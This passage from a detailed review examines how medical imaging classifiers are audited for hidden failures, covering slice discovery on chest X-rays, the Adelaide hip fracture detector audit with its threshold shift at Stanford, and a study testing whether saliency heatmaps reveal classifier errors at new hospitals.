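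Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already tried a simpler clustering of the network's internal numbers. It worked on the pneumothorax X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% in the cluster with few. It failed on X-rays of arms and hands, where the two clusters contained nearly equal shares of metal implants (29% and 26%) and of worn joints, even though the network detected implants with an AUROC of 0.98 and worn joints with an AUROC of only 0.76.

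### Planted failures in MIMIC-CXR

Most slice discovery methods look only at images, although hospitals also hold written reports and technical data about each X-ray. Liu and colleagues tested whether these help. They built faulty classifiers on purpose, so that they knew what the search ought to find, and planted three kinds of failure in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR:

- For pneumothorax, they made tubes and other devices common in the training images *without* the disease, so that a device counted as evidence against it.
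- For an enlarged heart, they left very few positive examples taken from the side (2% of the positives).
- For the presence of any finding, they gave 30% of the positive frontal X-rays the wrong label.

The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images, and kept only networks whose accuracy differed by at least 10% between the groups with and without the planted property. They measured Precision@10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. As a baseline, they calculated the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property.

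| Information used | Devices | Side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Technical data only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and technical data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and technical data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline, no search | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Extra information helped, but using all three sources was not always best. It gave the same result as the image alone for devices and a worse one for wrong labels, even though the image alone did no better than the baseline there. The most impressive result, 0.909 for side views, is also the least surprising, because the technical data include the direction of the view. A developer could have found that failure without clustering by breaking the results down by view.

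The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Each run produced up to five slices, and Liu and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted group to report the one with the highest Precision@10. An auditor who receives five slices from a real classifier cannot choose this way, because they do not know the hidden group in advance.

Text is more clearly useful for explaining the errors. The software compares the reports of misclassified X-rays with those of correctly classified X-rays from the same class and lists the words that are more prominent among the errors. It listed words such as "tube" and "line" for the device failure, and "lateral" for the side views. For the wrong labels, the word was "portable", which helps only readers who know that portable machines take frontal X-rays.

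However, the device experiment is the reverse of the real pneumothorax problem. Liu and colleagues' network failed on patients with devices, so the telltale words were in those patients' reports. Because CheXNet failed on patients without drains, a list of words that are unusually prominent among its errors would not contain "drain", and a developer would have to look for words that are missing.

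Liu and colleagues designed the system for outside auditors who have no access to a classifier's weights or training data. One of the three authors is a founder and director of the company Aival.

### Errors that begin in the image signal

A search can find a group of images only if their vectors differ from those of other images. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, a study from the company AZmed, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that a classifier's own representation is poorly suited to finding errors caused by the way an image was taken. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as detector noise. If blur hides the faint shadow of a pneumonia, the network's vector may resemble that of a healthy lung, and clustering will then put the missed patient among the healthy ones.

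Halimi and colleagues therefore cluster the images by their raw signal. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that cover half the chest to fine ones a few pixels wide. The software builds a profile of each image by measuring the strength of the waves at each level of fineness, averaged over all directions. Fine waves are weak in a blurred X-ray and strong in a noisy one. The clustering compares only the shapes of the profiles, so it treats two images as similar even if one is stronger at every level by the same factor.

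For each of three findings, the researchers trained networks on about 39,000 Stanford X-rays and also tested them on the other collections. To rule out chance, they sorted the test images into random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of positive and negative cases as the spectral clusters. The AUROC varied more between the spectral clusters than between the random groups, at times almost twice as much. This is good evidence that errors are related to the signal.

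The largest drops occurred among the outliers, a group Halimi and colleagues formed by pooling every cluster of fewer than ten images. On X-rays from other hospitals, this group's AUROC was lower than that of the whole test set in seven of nine comparisons, by 0.021 to 0.209. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the outliers' AUROC was 0.645, while every group defined by age, sex or beam direction scored at least 0.824. On Stanford images, which resembled the training data, the outliers did about as well as the rest.

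It is hard to call this pool a slice, because its members may have nothing in common except being unusual. The researchers could not readily explain the differences by visible features or patient demographics. A hospital could still use the profile, since software can calculate it for a new X-ray before anyone knows the diagnosis and flag unusual images for a more careful reading. But the network did better on the outliers in two of the nine comparisons, so a hospital would have to check on its own X-rays whether the network does better or worse on outliers.

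The argument against using the classifier's own representation is still mostly untested. Halimi and colleagues compared their method with two detectors of unusual images and, in one case, with groups from the patient records, but not with Domino or the method of Olesen and colleagues. There is also evidence against the argument, because networks can identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly and many foundation models arrange X-rays by source. The vectors therefore keep at least some traces of how an image was taken, but it is not known whether these include the traces that cause errors.

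### From a slice to a safer product

Naming a slice gives only a hypothesis about what causes its errors. When Olesen and colleagues searched for errors on atelectasis, they noticed cables from heart monitors. Among X-rays without atelectasis, the cables appeared in 95% of the images they sampled from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Among X-rays with atelectasis, the cables were instead less common in the worst slice (50%) than in the best (99%). A network that treated cables as a sign of disease would produce this pattern.

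But patients on a heart monitor are also likely to be sicker, and staff may X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, so the network could be responding to the cables, the illness or the type of X-ray. For drains, the researchers equalised the shares, and the gap between the sexes shrank. However, the best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, which the researchers did not follow up. They report no such test for the cables.

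No published study appears to have followed a slice from its discovery by software to a changed product and then to fewer missed patients. The chest drain example comes closest because developers responded to it, although a radiologist found the problem by eye, much as in the audit of a hip fracture detector discussed in the next section. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype trained on outlines of the collapsed lung's edge as well as yes-or-no labels, with the aim of reducing this kind of bias.

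Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a product already on the market. Its developers had trained it to detect 124 findings, including chest drains, which should have made it less likely to mistake a drain for a pneumothorax. On 2,557 chest examinations, its AUROC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. The AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.968, for patients who were not upright. Patient position was the only property tested that was not among the 124 labels.

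For a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, this is a far better result than CheXNet's 0.77. It doesn't show that the extra labels were the reason, because Seah and colleagues did not test a version trained without them, and pneumothoraces are harder to see in patients lying down anyway. The company paid for the study and employed most of the authors. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain. The study used old X-rays, so it could not measure whether doctors using the product missed fewer patients.

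## The audit of a hip fracture detector before clinical use

A radiologist can also find a group of cases that a classifier handles poorly by reading its mistakes one at a time, ideally before any hospital relies on the classifier. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who led the study of chest drains, did this with a hip fracture detector she had helped to develop. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared the detector with radiologists, tested it on X-rays from a hospital in another country and then audited its errors. The detector did better than every doctor in the comparison, but it missed a quarter of the fractures at the second hospital.

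### Better than the radiologists in Adelaide

A hip fracture, or proximal femoral fracture, is a break in the upper end of the thigh bone. In up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray is inconclusive and doctors order more imaging. About a third of these patients have a fracture, and for them the delay can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death.

The training data came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and covered 2005 to 2015. The researchers split each frontal X-ray of the pelvis into a left and a right hip and trained a 172-layer network on 45,786 hips, of which 4,861 (11%) were fractured. They set aside another 4,577 hips from emergency patients for testing, 640 of them fractured. The labels for these test images were much better than CheXNet's because the researchers combined the radiology reports with later scans, surgical records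 and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 585 of the 640 fractures.

To compare the detector with doctors, the researchers drew 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without from the test images. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read all 400 on high-quality monitors. The detector had an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. At its chosen threshold, it had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. The best figures for any radiologist were 94.5% and 97.5%, so the detector's lead in sensitivity was two fractures out of 200.

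The scoring also favoured the detector. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two options in between for requesting further imaging, and only "definitely fracture" counted as positive. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues chose this rule because the detector is supposed to spare patients the further imaging. When they also counted the radiologists' uncertain fracture answers as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, with a margin of error that includes the detector's 0.994. The researchers note that this second analysis doesn't reflect clinical practice, but it suggests that much of the gap came from doctors' caution and not from missed fractures.

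### The same threshold at Stanford

The external validation used 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUROC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. That figure alone would have made the test look successful, but at the threshold from Adelaide, 0.62, the detector caught only 30 of the 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that this would make it clinically unusable at the new site.

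They then looked for a threshold that would restore the sensitivity and had to go down to 0.0001. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 hips, of which 140 have a fracture, as among Adelaide's emergency patients:

| Hospital and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 94.5% | 99.1% | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% | 35 | 0 |
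| Stanford, 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% | 4 | 105 |

The Stanford rows are rough estimates because they rest on 40 hips with a fracture and 41 without. The new threshold is especially unreliable. To catch more than 95% of 40 fractures, a detector has to catch at least 39, so the threshold depends on the second-lowest score among the 40. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same images they used to measure its performance. A threshold of 0.0001 could be far too high or too low for a hospital that adopted it without further testing.

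The change in scores remains unexplained. In an earlier version of the paper, included in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), the researchers admit that they have no reasonable explanation. They add that a model which keeps its AUROC at a new hospital should, on the face of it, also keep roughly the same sensitivity and specificity. The published version omits this passage.

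The expectation in that passage is mistaken, because the AUROC measures only ranking. If something about the images at another hospital halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a fracture that would have scored 0.9 would score 0.45 and fall below the threshold of 0.62. The cause of the lower scores at Stanford is still unknown, but it could have been the machines, the image processing or the patients.

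### Ten errors, reviewed by hand

The detector made ten errors on the 400 hips used to compare it with radiologists: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. The researchers first checked whether it did worse in groups defined by properties they had chosen in advance, such as age, sex and fracture type, and found nothing alarming. The radiologists had a higher AUROC than the detector only for subtle fractures (0.982 against 0.964), and there were only nine such fractures.

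Oakden-Rayner then looked at the errors and noticed that several of the hips had unusual bones. She went back through all 400 images and found six hips with either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint) or Paget's disease, in which the body rebuilds bone abnormally. The detector was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. By the paper's count of the remaining errors, these three were two missed fractures and the study's only false alarm.

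Three out of six is weak evidence for a rate of 50%, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner also defined the group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. The researchers acknowledge that their subgroup results are not statistically reliable and say they were looking for possible weaknesses. But they reviewed only the ten errors among the 400, although the published rates imply about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms in the full set of 4,577 test hips. They also left out the ten fractures that the detector missed at Stanford, so the paper doesn't report whether those had anything in common.

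Another of the ten errors surprised the researchers because the detector missed a fracture whose broken ends were well out of line, which a doctor would normally see at once. In saliency maps, the detector tended to focus on the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists trace to check whether a hip is intact. In this patient, the displaced fragments happened to form a plausible curve, so the detector may have mistaken the hip for an intact one. The researchers say, however, that little can be determined from a single error.

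The subgroup results would not have revealed this error. The reported AUROC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If these figures are right, the missed fracture scored higher than nearly every healthy hip in the comparison but still fell below 0.62. The detector may therefore have ranked the fracture correctly, in which case a lower threshold would have caught it.

In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says that only the audit detected the risks. That is fair for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, but ordinary external validation revealed the problem with the threshold. Only about a third of studies in the field had done such validation, according to a review that the paper cites.

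### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind this audit. Under its definition, even a correct output is an error if it clearly comes from a flawed process. A pneumonia classifier that gets the right answer from the marker in the corner would be an example, because it is likely to fail later. (Xiaoxuan Liu is not the Liu of the slice discovery study.) The University of Birmingham's *AI in health* presents the audit as a step towards AI that is safe for all patients and not only on average.

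The auditor begins with the scope, meaning what the software is for and what it should achieve. The hip detector is used to find fractures on frontal X-rays of emergency patients. A positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, more imaging. The hoped-for benefits are faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The scope must also state the exclusions. The researchers left out hips with metal implants because fractures look different there, which removed 18,981 of 69,344 hips (27%). The software detects such hips and skips them.

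Next, the auditor maps how errors could do harm. Liu and colleagues use an engineering technique called failure mode and effects analysis, which lists what could go wrong at each step of a process and what would follow. The auditor then scores each risk for severity and frequency. For the hip detector, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no action needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The full method has a third score for how likely staff are to catch the failure before it does harm. The hip detector's auditors left this score out because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same.

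The combined score is useful only for deciding what to look at first. If the auditor multiplies severity by frequency, as engineers often do, a rare fatal error and a trivial but very frequent one both score 4. Liu and colleagues warn against using the score to measure safety or set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

Mapping also covers the known weaknesses of similar software. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that networks can pick up information about the patient and the hospital's procedures from hip X-rays and use it to predict fractures. An auditor who knows this would want to compare results between X-ray machines. The Adelaide researchers could not, because their data did not record which machine took each image.

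The auditor then collects the test material and looks for groups of cases on which the detector performs poorly. Some characteristics that define these groups, such as age and sex, are already in the records. Others depend on medical knowledge, and someone has to label them first, as Oakden-Rayner did for the location and displacement of each fracture. Liu and colleagues also recommend testing deliberately difficult or altered images, and cite the COVID-19 study that swapped side markers. The hip study's methods do not include such a test, which would have suited the displaced fracture because an auditor could edit the X-ray to break the false curve and see whether the score rises.

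In addition to these tests, the auditor reviews the errors by hand, which is how the abnormal bones were found. If a review suggests a new group, the auditor labels every case in it, including those the software got right, and calculates the group's error rate. The auditor's results are then used to decide what to change and are reported to developers and users.

Finally, the auditor plans the next audit. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the hospital stops using the software immediately. Repeating the audit matters more than usual for the hip detector because nobody knows what lowered the scores at Stanford, and a new X-ray machine in Adelaide could do the same.

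### Acting on an error without an explanation

None of the three problems with the hip detector has an established cause, but a hospital could still respond to each of them. The most obvious response to the Stanford result is to set a new threshold, which the hospital can do without knowing why the scores changed if it has enough local X-rays with known diagnoses. For every 1,000 hips, the lower threshold in the table prevents 31 missed fractures but adds 105 false alarms, many of which would lead to the extra scans that the detector was meant to avoid.

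A hospital could restrict the detector's use in patients with abnormal bones. Liu and colleagues report that the audit's recommendations were to monitor false alarms in deformed hips further, and to exclude such hips from the intended use if the weakness proved real. A restriction only works if someone can identify the patients before the software processes the image. A radiographer may notice a badly deformed femoral head while taking the X-ray, but mild Paget's disease is easier to overlook. Liu and colleagues also worry that excluding groups of patients could create a two-tier service.

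A developer can instead train on the difficult cases. Gao, Soh and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a deep learning algorithm in the detection of hip fractures*, used more than 40,000 images and kept X-rays with implants, other diseases and poor technical quality. They report a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 96.3%. Averages like these still don't show how well the software performs on a hip with Paget's disease.

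If the detector is still used on everyone, the hospital can warn the people who read its results. A radiologist who knows about the weakness can disregard the output when the bone looks abnormal. But emergency doctors often start treatment before the radiologist's report arrives, so the warning has to reach them too, and they may be less able to act on it. In the Adelaide study, five doctors who were not radiologists and read the images on ordinary monitors had an AUROC of 0.902.

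The hospital can also monitor the detector's performance on the weak group, hips with abnormal bones. Hip fractures suit this better than most findings, because surgical records later confirm most of them. Monitoring would be slow, though, because six of the 400 hips in the study had abnormal bones. At that rate, a hospital would have to check about 2,000 hips to find 30 such cases.

The missed displaced fracture leaves the fewest options because one case doesn't define a group to exclude or monitor. The remaining protection is a person who looks at every X-ray, including those the detector classifies as normal. To remove that person, a developer would have to explain in the safety case why such misses are rare enough to accept, but a single unexplained example gives no basis for estimating how often they occur.

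### Outside checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to test models at several hospitals, but most of this testing differs from an audit of a product in use. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model*, built and tested a model that detects and grades fractures of the femoral neck, using 10,010 images from 806 patients at four Chinese hospitals. Because they tested their own model on old images, their study can't show how a hospital responds when it finds a fault in a product it has bought.

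The 2025 study by Fang and colleagues comes closer because it was an outside check of a commercial detector of bleeding in the head, but it did not examine whether a hospital changed its use of the product as a result. The Adelaide audit cannot answer that question either, because it took place before clinical use. The Adelaide researchers planned a randomised trial as the next step.

### What an audit costs

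A hospital that wants to set its own threshold needs local X-rays with reliable diagnoses. Measuring a sensitivity of about 95% to within three percentage points takes roughly 200 fractures. If 14% of hips are fractured, staff would have to establish the correct diagnosis for more than 1,400 hips. Searching the surgical records would find most fractures faster, but would miss patients who had no operation. Many other findings are not confirmed by an operation, and Liu and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely collect the correct answer for each case once software is in use.

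Experts' time is also scarce. The Adelaide researchers used 400 images because they did not think they could ask busy radiologists to read more. Oakden-Rayner concedes in her thesis that labelling and auditing are time-consuming, but argues that no other reliable method exists. Software that searches for groups of cases where a model fails can shorten the work, but someone still has to look at the images it selects. Australia's college of radiologists has recommended that every imaging department using AI appoint a radiologist to audit it regularly. According to Liu and colleagues, few clinicians have the necessary training.

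The third requirement is access, which the vendor controls. Companies rarely let outsiders see a model's code, weights or training data. Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit without these if they can submit their own images and see the results, and call on developers to allow this. For the threshold problem, an auditor would need the actual scores, because an auditor who sees only "fracture" or "no fracture" can't tell how far the scores have moved.

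The Adelaide team had none of these difficulties, because it was auditing its own detector and had the model, the test images and the design documents. But auditing its own detector also meant the audit was not independent. The researchers offered the model to anyone who asked, but their agreement with the state health service did not allow them to share the X-rays, so another group could repeat the audit only with X-rays from its own patients.

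## Testing whether heatmaps reveal errors at a new hospital

The Adelaide audit depended on X-rays with known diagnoses. A radiologist reading a new X-ray has only what the software displays, often a heatmap called a saliency map. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software mark the supposed location of a finding. The hope is that a doctor will distrust a flag if the heatmap highlights the wrong place.

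In a November 2026 preprint, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors. The heatmaps for wrong flags were usually about as plausible as those for correct flags. The classifier's own score was a better but still weak guide to its errors.

### How software makes a heatmap

The study's main method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It uses the last stage of the network at which the numbers still correspond to places in the image. In one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, this stage divides the X-ray into a 10 by 10 grid and holds 1,024 numbers for each cell. These numbers form 1,024 grids, called channels, and each channel has high values where the image contains a certain pattern, such as a sharp edge or a hazy patch.

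Suppose the heatmap is for pneumonia. The software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if a channel's value rose slightly in each cell, then averages these changes to get one weight for that channel. For each cell, it multiplies every channel's value by the channel's weight and adds up the products. It sets negative totals to zero because they count against pneumonia. It then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it. Each cell is a tenth of the image wide, so on an X-ray 35 cm across, the map can't show detail much finer than 3.5 cm.

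The study also used LIME and SHAP, which work differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction. For an X-ray, the software blanks out random combinations of patches, records the score each time and fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the patches that remain. A patch's weight in the formula is its importance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. Chapagai and colleagues estimated these values by comparing each X-ray with 50 others from the NIH.

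### Earlier tests of saliency maps

A heatmap can look convincing even when it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so replacing them should change any heatmap that explains the network's output.

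Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce much sharper pictures, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients, another method, still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the numbers behind the picture had changed.

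Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Whether a method passes depends partly on the test's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a reworked version of the test that combines several objects in one image.

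Passing this test only means that a map depends on what the network has learned. In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Saporta and colleagues tested whether maps also point to the disease by comparing seven methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford. Grad-CAM generally did best, but the hottest point of its map fell inside the finding 29% less often than the point a radiologist had marked, and 66% less often for lung lesions. The maps were worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The network detected tubes and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point was on the device in only 36% of cases.

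A misplaced heatmap may mean that the network used the wrong evidence, or that it used the right evidence and the saliency method misrepresented it. Saporta and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell which, and warn that a hospital could reject a good classifier because of a misleading heatmap.

Their comparison with radiologists also covered only findings that the network had correctly detected, so it couldn't show whether maps look different when the network is wrong. Many developers' checks have the same limitation. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps, all from correctly classified X-rays, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. If maps from misclassified X-rays would score just as high, doctors can't use a map's plausibility to judge whether the output is correct.

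### Two networks at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on the NIH X-rays, one with the 121-layer design of CheXNet and the other a vision transformer. A vision transformer is a newer type of network that divides the image into patches (here 400) and combines information from all of them at every stage. They tested both networks on X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, for up to 12 findings. Each pair of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision.

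| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Flags, 121-layer network | 19,862 | 480 | 1,160 |
| Share of these flags that were false | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Flags, transformer | 20,214 | 679 | 1,502 |
| Share of these flags that were false | 66% | 49% | 63% |

The total of 303,768 decisions per network overstates the evidence on flags at new hospitals, because 86% of the decisions come from the training hospital and the great majority are findings that the network did not flag. The results on flags at new hospitals come from a few hundred cases at Stanford and somewhat more in Hanoi. The labels at these two hospitals are good because panels of three or five radiologists agreed on them. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the "false" flags at the NIH are probably real findings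 that the labels missed.

### One case of edema out of 121

The researchers used NIH images to set a threshold for each finding. Before looking at any heatmaps, they found that these thresholds didn't work at Stanford. With the same threshold, the 121-layer network detected 42.4% of cases of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) at the NIH but only one of 121 cases (0.8%) at Stanford. The transformer detected none of the Stanford cases.

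Both networks could still rank the patients. The 121-layer network's AUROC for edema was 0.83 at Stanford, down from 0.91 at the NIH, but almost all the scores were below the threshold. The hip fracture detector had a milder form of the same problem at Stanford.

To fix this, a hospital needs to adjust each threshold separately instead of lowering them all. The 121-layer network's sensitivity for an enlarged heart also fell, from 40.9% to 13.6%, but the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. If the software displayed heatmaps only for flagged findings, 120 of the 121 patients would have had no heatmap for edema.

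### Putting numbers on plausibility and confidence

Chapagai and colleagues measured how plausible a heatmap looks using a score they call anatomical enrichment. Another network outlines the lungs and heart, and the software draws a slightly enlarged boundary around them. Enrichment is the share of the heatmap's total intensity inside this boundary, divided by the share of the image inside it.

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's intensity, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image would have an enrichment of 1, and a map entirely inside the region would have 2. Dividing by the region's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the region covered 60% of the image, the same 80% would give an enrichment of 1.33.

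Their main measure of confidence is the decision margin, the distance between the score *p* and the threshold *t* on a logarithmic scale:

*m* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)]

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.6 has a margin of 1.25 and a score of 0.32 has a margin of 0.09. Both scores produce a flag, but 0.32 does so only narrowly. Below the threshold the margin is negative, and its size shows how clearly the network ruled out the finding. As a further check, the researchers mirrored each X-ray and measured how much the score changed.

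They then calculated an AUROC for detecting errors. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence, or higher enrichment, than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Plausible maps on wrong flags

The heatmaps often missed the disease. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding in 57.5% of cases for the 121-layer network and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists' own points did so in 88.8%. For flagged findings, the AUROCs for detecting errors were:

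| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121-layer network: margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| 121-layer network: enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Transformer: margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer: enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

Enrichment detected errors at or near chance level everywhere except for the 121-layer network in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. Enrichment could still have been useful alongside the margin if it had caught different errors. To test this, the researchers used half of the NIH test patients to fit two formulas, one combining the margin and the mirror check and the other also including enrichment. They then compared the formulas on the other half and at the new hospitals. For flags, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005. For findings that the networks had not flagged, the largest gain was 0.008.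 Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the gain was at most 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the 121-layer network's 1,160 flags were false. The share was 42.1% among the half with the largest margins and 50.3% among the half with the highest heatmap enrichment. A hospital that sorted its flags by heatmap and kept the top 580 would therefore have kept about 292 false ones, compared with about 244 if it had sorted them by margin. At the NIH, sorting by heatmap was slightly worse than not sorting (64.8% false, against 63.6%).

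The detector with enrichment did worse in Hanoi because plausible maps were related differently to correct flags there. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the formula treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps went with correct flags. The effect at the NIH was tiny, and enrichment alone was indistinguishable from chance there, but including it lowered the detector's AUROC in Hanoi from 0.669 to 0.646. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the two sites, so the change is not specific to Grad-CAM.

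Chapagai and colleagues suspect that most of the change comes from the mix of findings. Heatmaps for infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadows in the lung, are among the least concentrated on the chest. About 18% of the NIH test X-rays have this label, compared with 58 of the 3,000 from Hanoi (about 2%). The 121-layer network still flagged infiltration 195 times in Hanoi, so at least 137 of those flags were false. These false flags alone would make a diffuse map look like a sign of error in Hanoi, even if correct and wrong infiltration flags had identical maps. When the researchers compared only flags for the same finding, enrichment was close to chance at both sites.

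Enrichment did help detect missed findings, but only after the researchers had refitted the formula with labelled cases from each hospital. The AUROC then rose by up to 0.052, for the transformer at Stanford. Refitting didn't help with flags at any site. Missed findings had more concentrated maps, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. Many had real evidence in the chest that fell just short of the threshold. This is the study's best result for heatmaps, though it comes from an analysis added afterwards. The researchers argue that a hospital with labelled local cases should use them to reset its thresholds instead of refitting the formula.

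### Why a false flag comes with a convincing map

For many networks, including the 121-layer one, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as a second opinion. At the last stage the network averages each channel over the whole grid, a step known as global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. With *N* cells, a value *A*ₖ(*i*) for channel *k* in cell *i*, a weight *w*ₖ for each channel and a constant *b*, the score before its conversion to the range from 0 to 1 is

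*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*N*) Σᵢ *A*ₖ(*i*)

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can add up the channels within each cell first and then average over the cells:

*z* − *b* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *M*(*i*), where *M*(*i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*)

The grid of values *M*(*i*) is the class activation map, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced to locate objects. The map's average is the score minus a constant. Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative values removed. Raising channel *k* by 1 in any cell raises *z* by *w*ₖ/*N*, so Grad-CAM's weight for the channel is *w*ₖ divided by the number of cells.

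An example grid has four cells and two channels, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of 0. The first channel has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and the second has 0, 2, 2, 0. Both channels average 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The map is 4, −1, −1, 0, which also averages 0.5. Moving the 4 from the first cell to the last would change the map but not the score.

The map therefore contains only evidence that the score already includes, and shows where in the image it lies. In principle the location could still reveal errors, and enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin among flags. But a high score requires high values somewhere on the map, and for the 121-layer network these were nearly always concentrated in the chest, whether or not the patient had the disease. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, so a confident false flag will normally come with a bright patch over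 the lungs or heart.

The derivation doesn't apply to the transformer, which has no such averaging step, but the transformer's heatmaps were just as unhelpful with all three methods. Both networks also passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues, so a heatmap can depend on what the network has learned and still fail to show when the network is wrong.

### What enrichment leaves out

Enrichment reduces a heatmap to a single number, which omits details a radiologist would see. A map that highlights the wrong lung has the same enrichment as one that highlights the correct one. If a flag for a nodule came with a bright patch over the heart, a radiologist would be suspicious, but enrichment would not reflect the problem. Chapagai and colleagues also did not test whether disagreement between methods is a warning sign, although LIME's results often differed considerably from those of the other two.

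A heatmap may also help by showing a radiologist where to look. If she finds healthy lung in the highlighted patch, she has a good reason to reject the flag, but that reason comes from the X-ray, not the heatmap. The study had no human readers, so it can't show how often this happens, or how often a highlighted patch instead persuades someone to accept a false flag. The next section describes relevant experiments on clinicians.

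Few of the 121-layer network's heatmaps were concentrated outside the chest, so shortcuts outside the lungs, such as the letter in the corner of the COVID-19 X-rays, can't explain many of the errors in this study. But a heatmap over the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the traces that identified the hospital in the NIH images also ran through the lungs.

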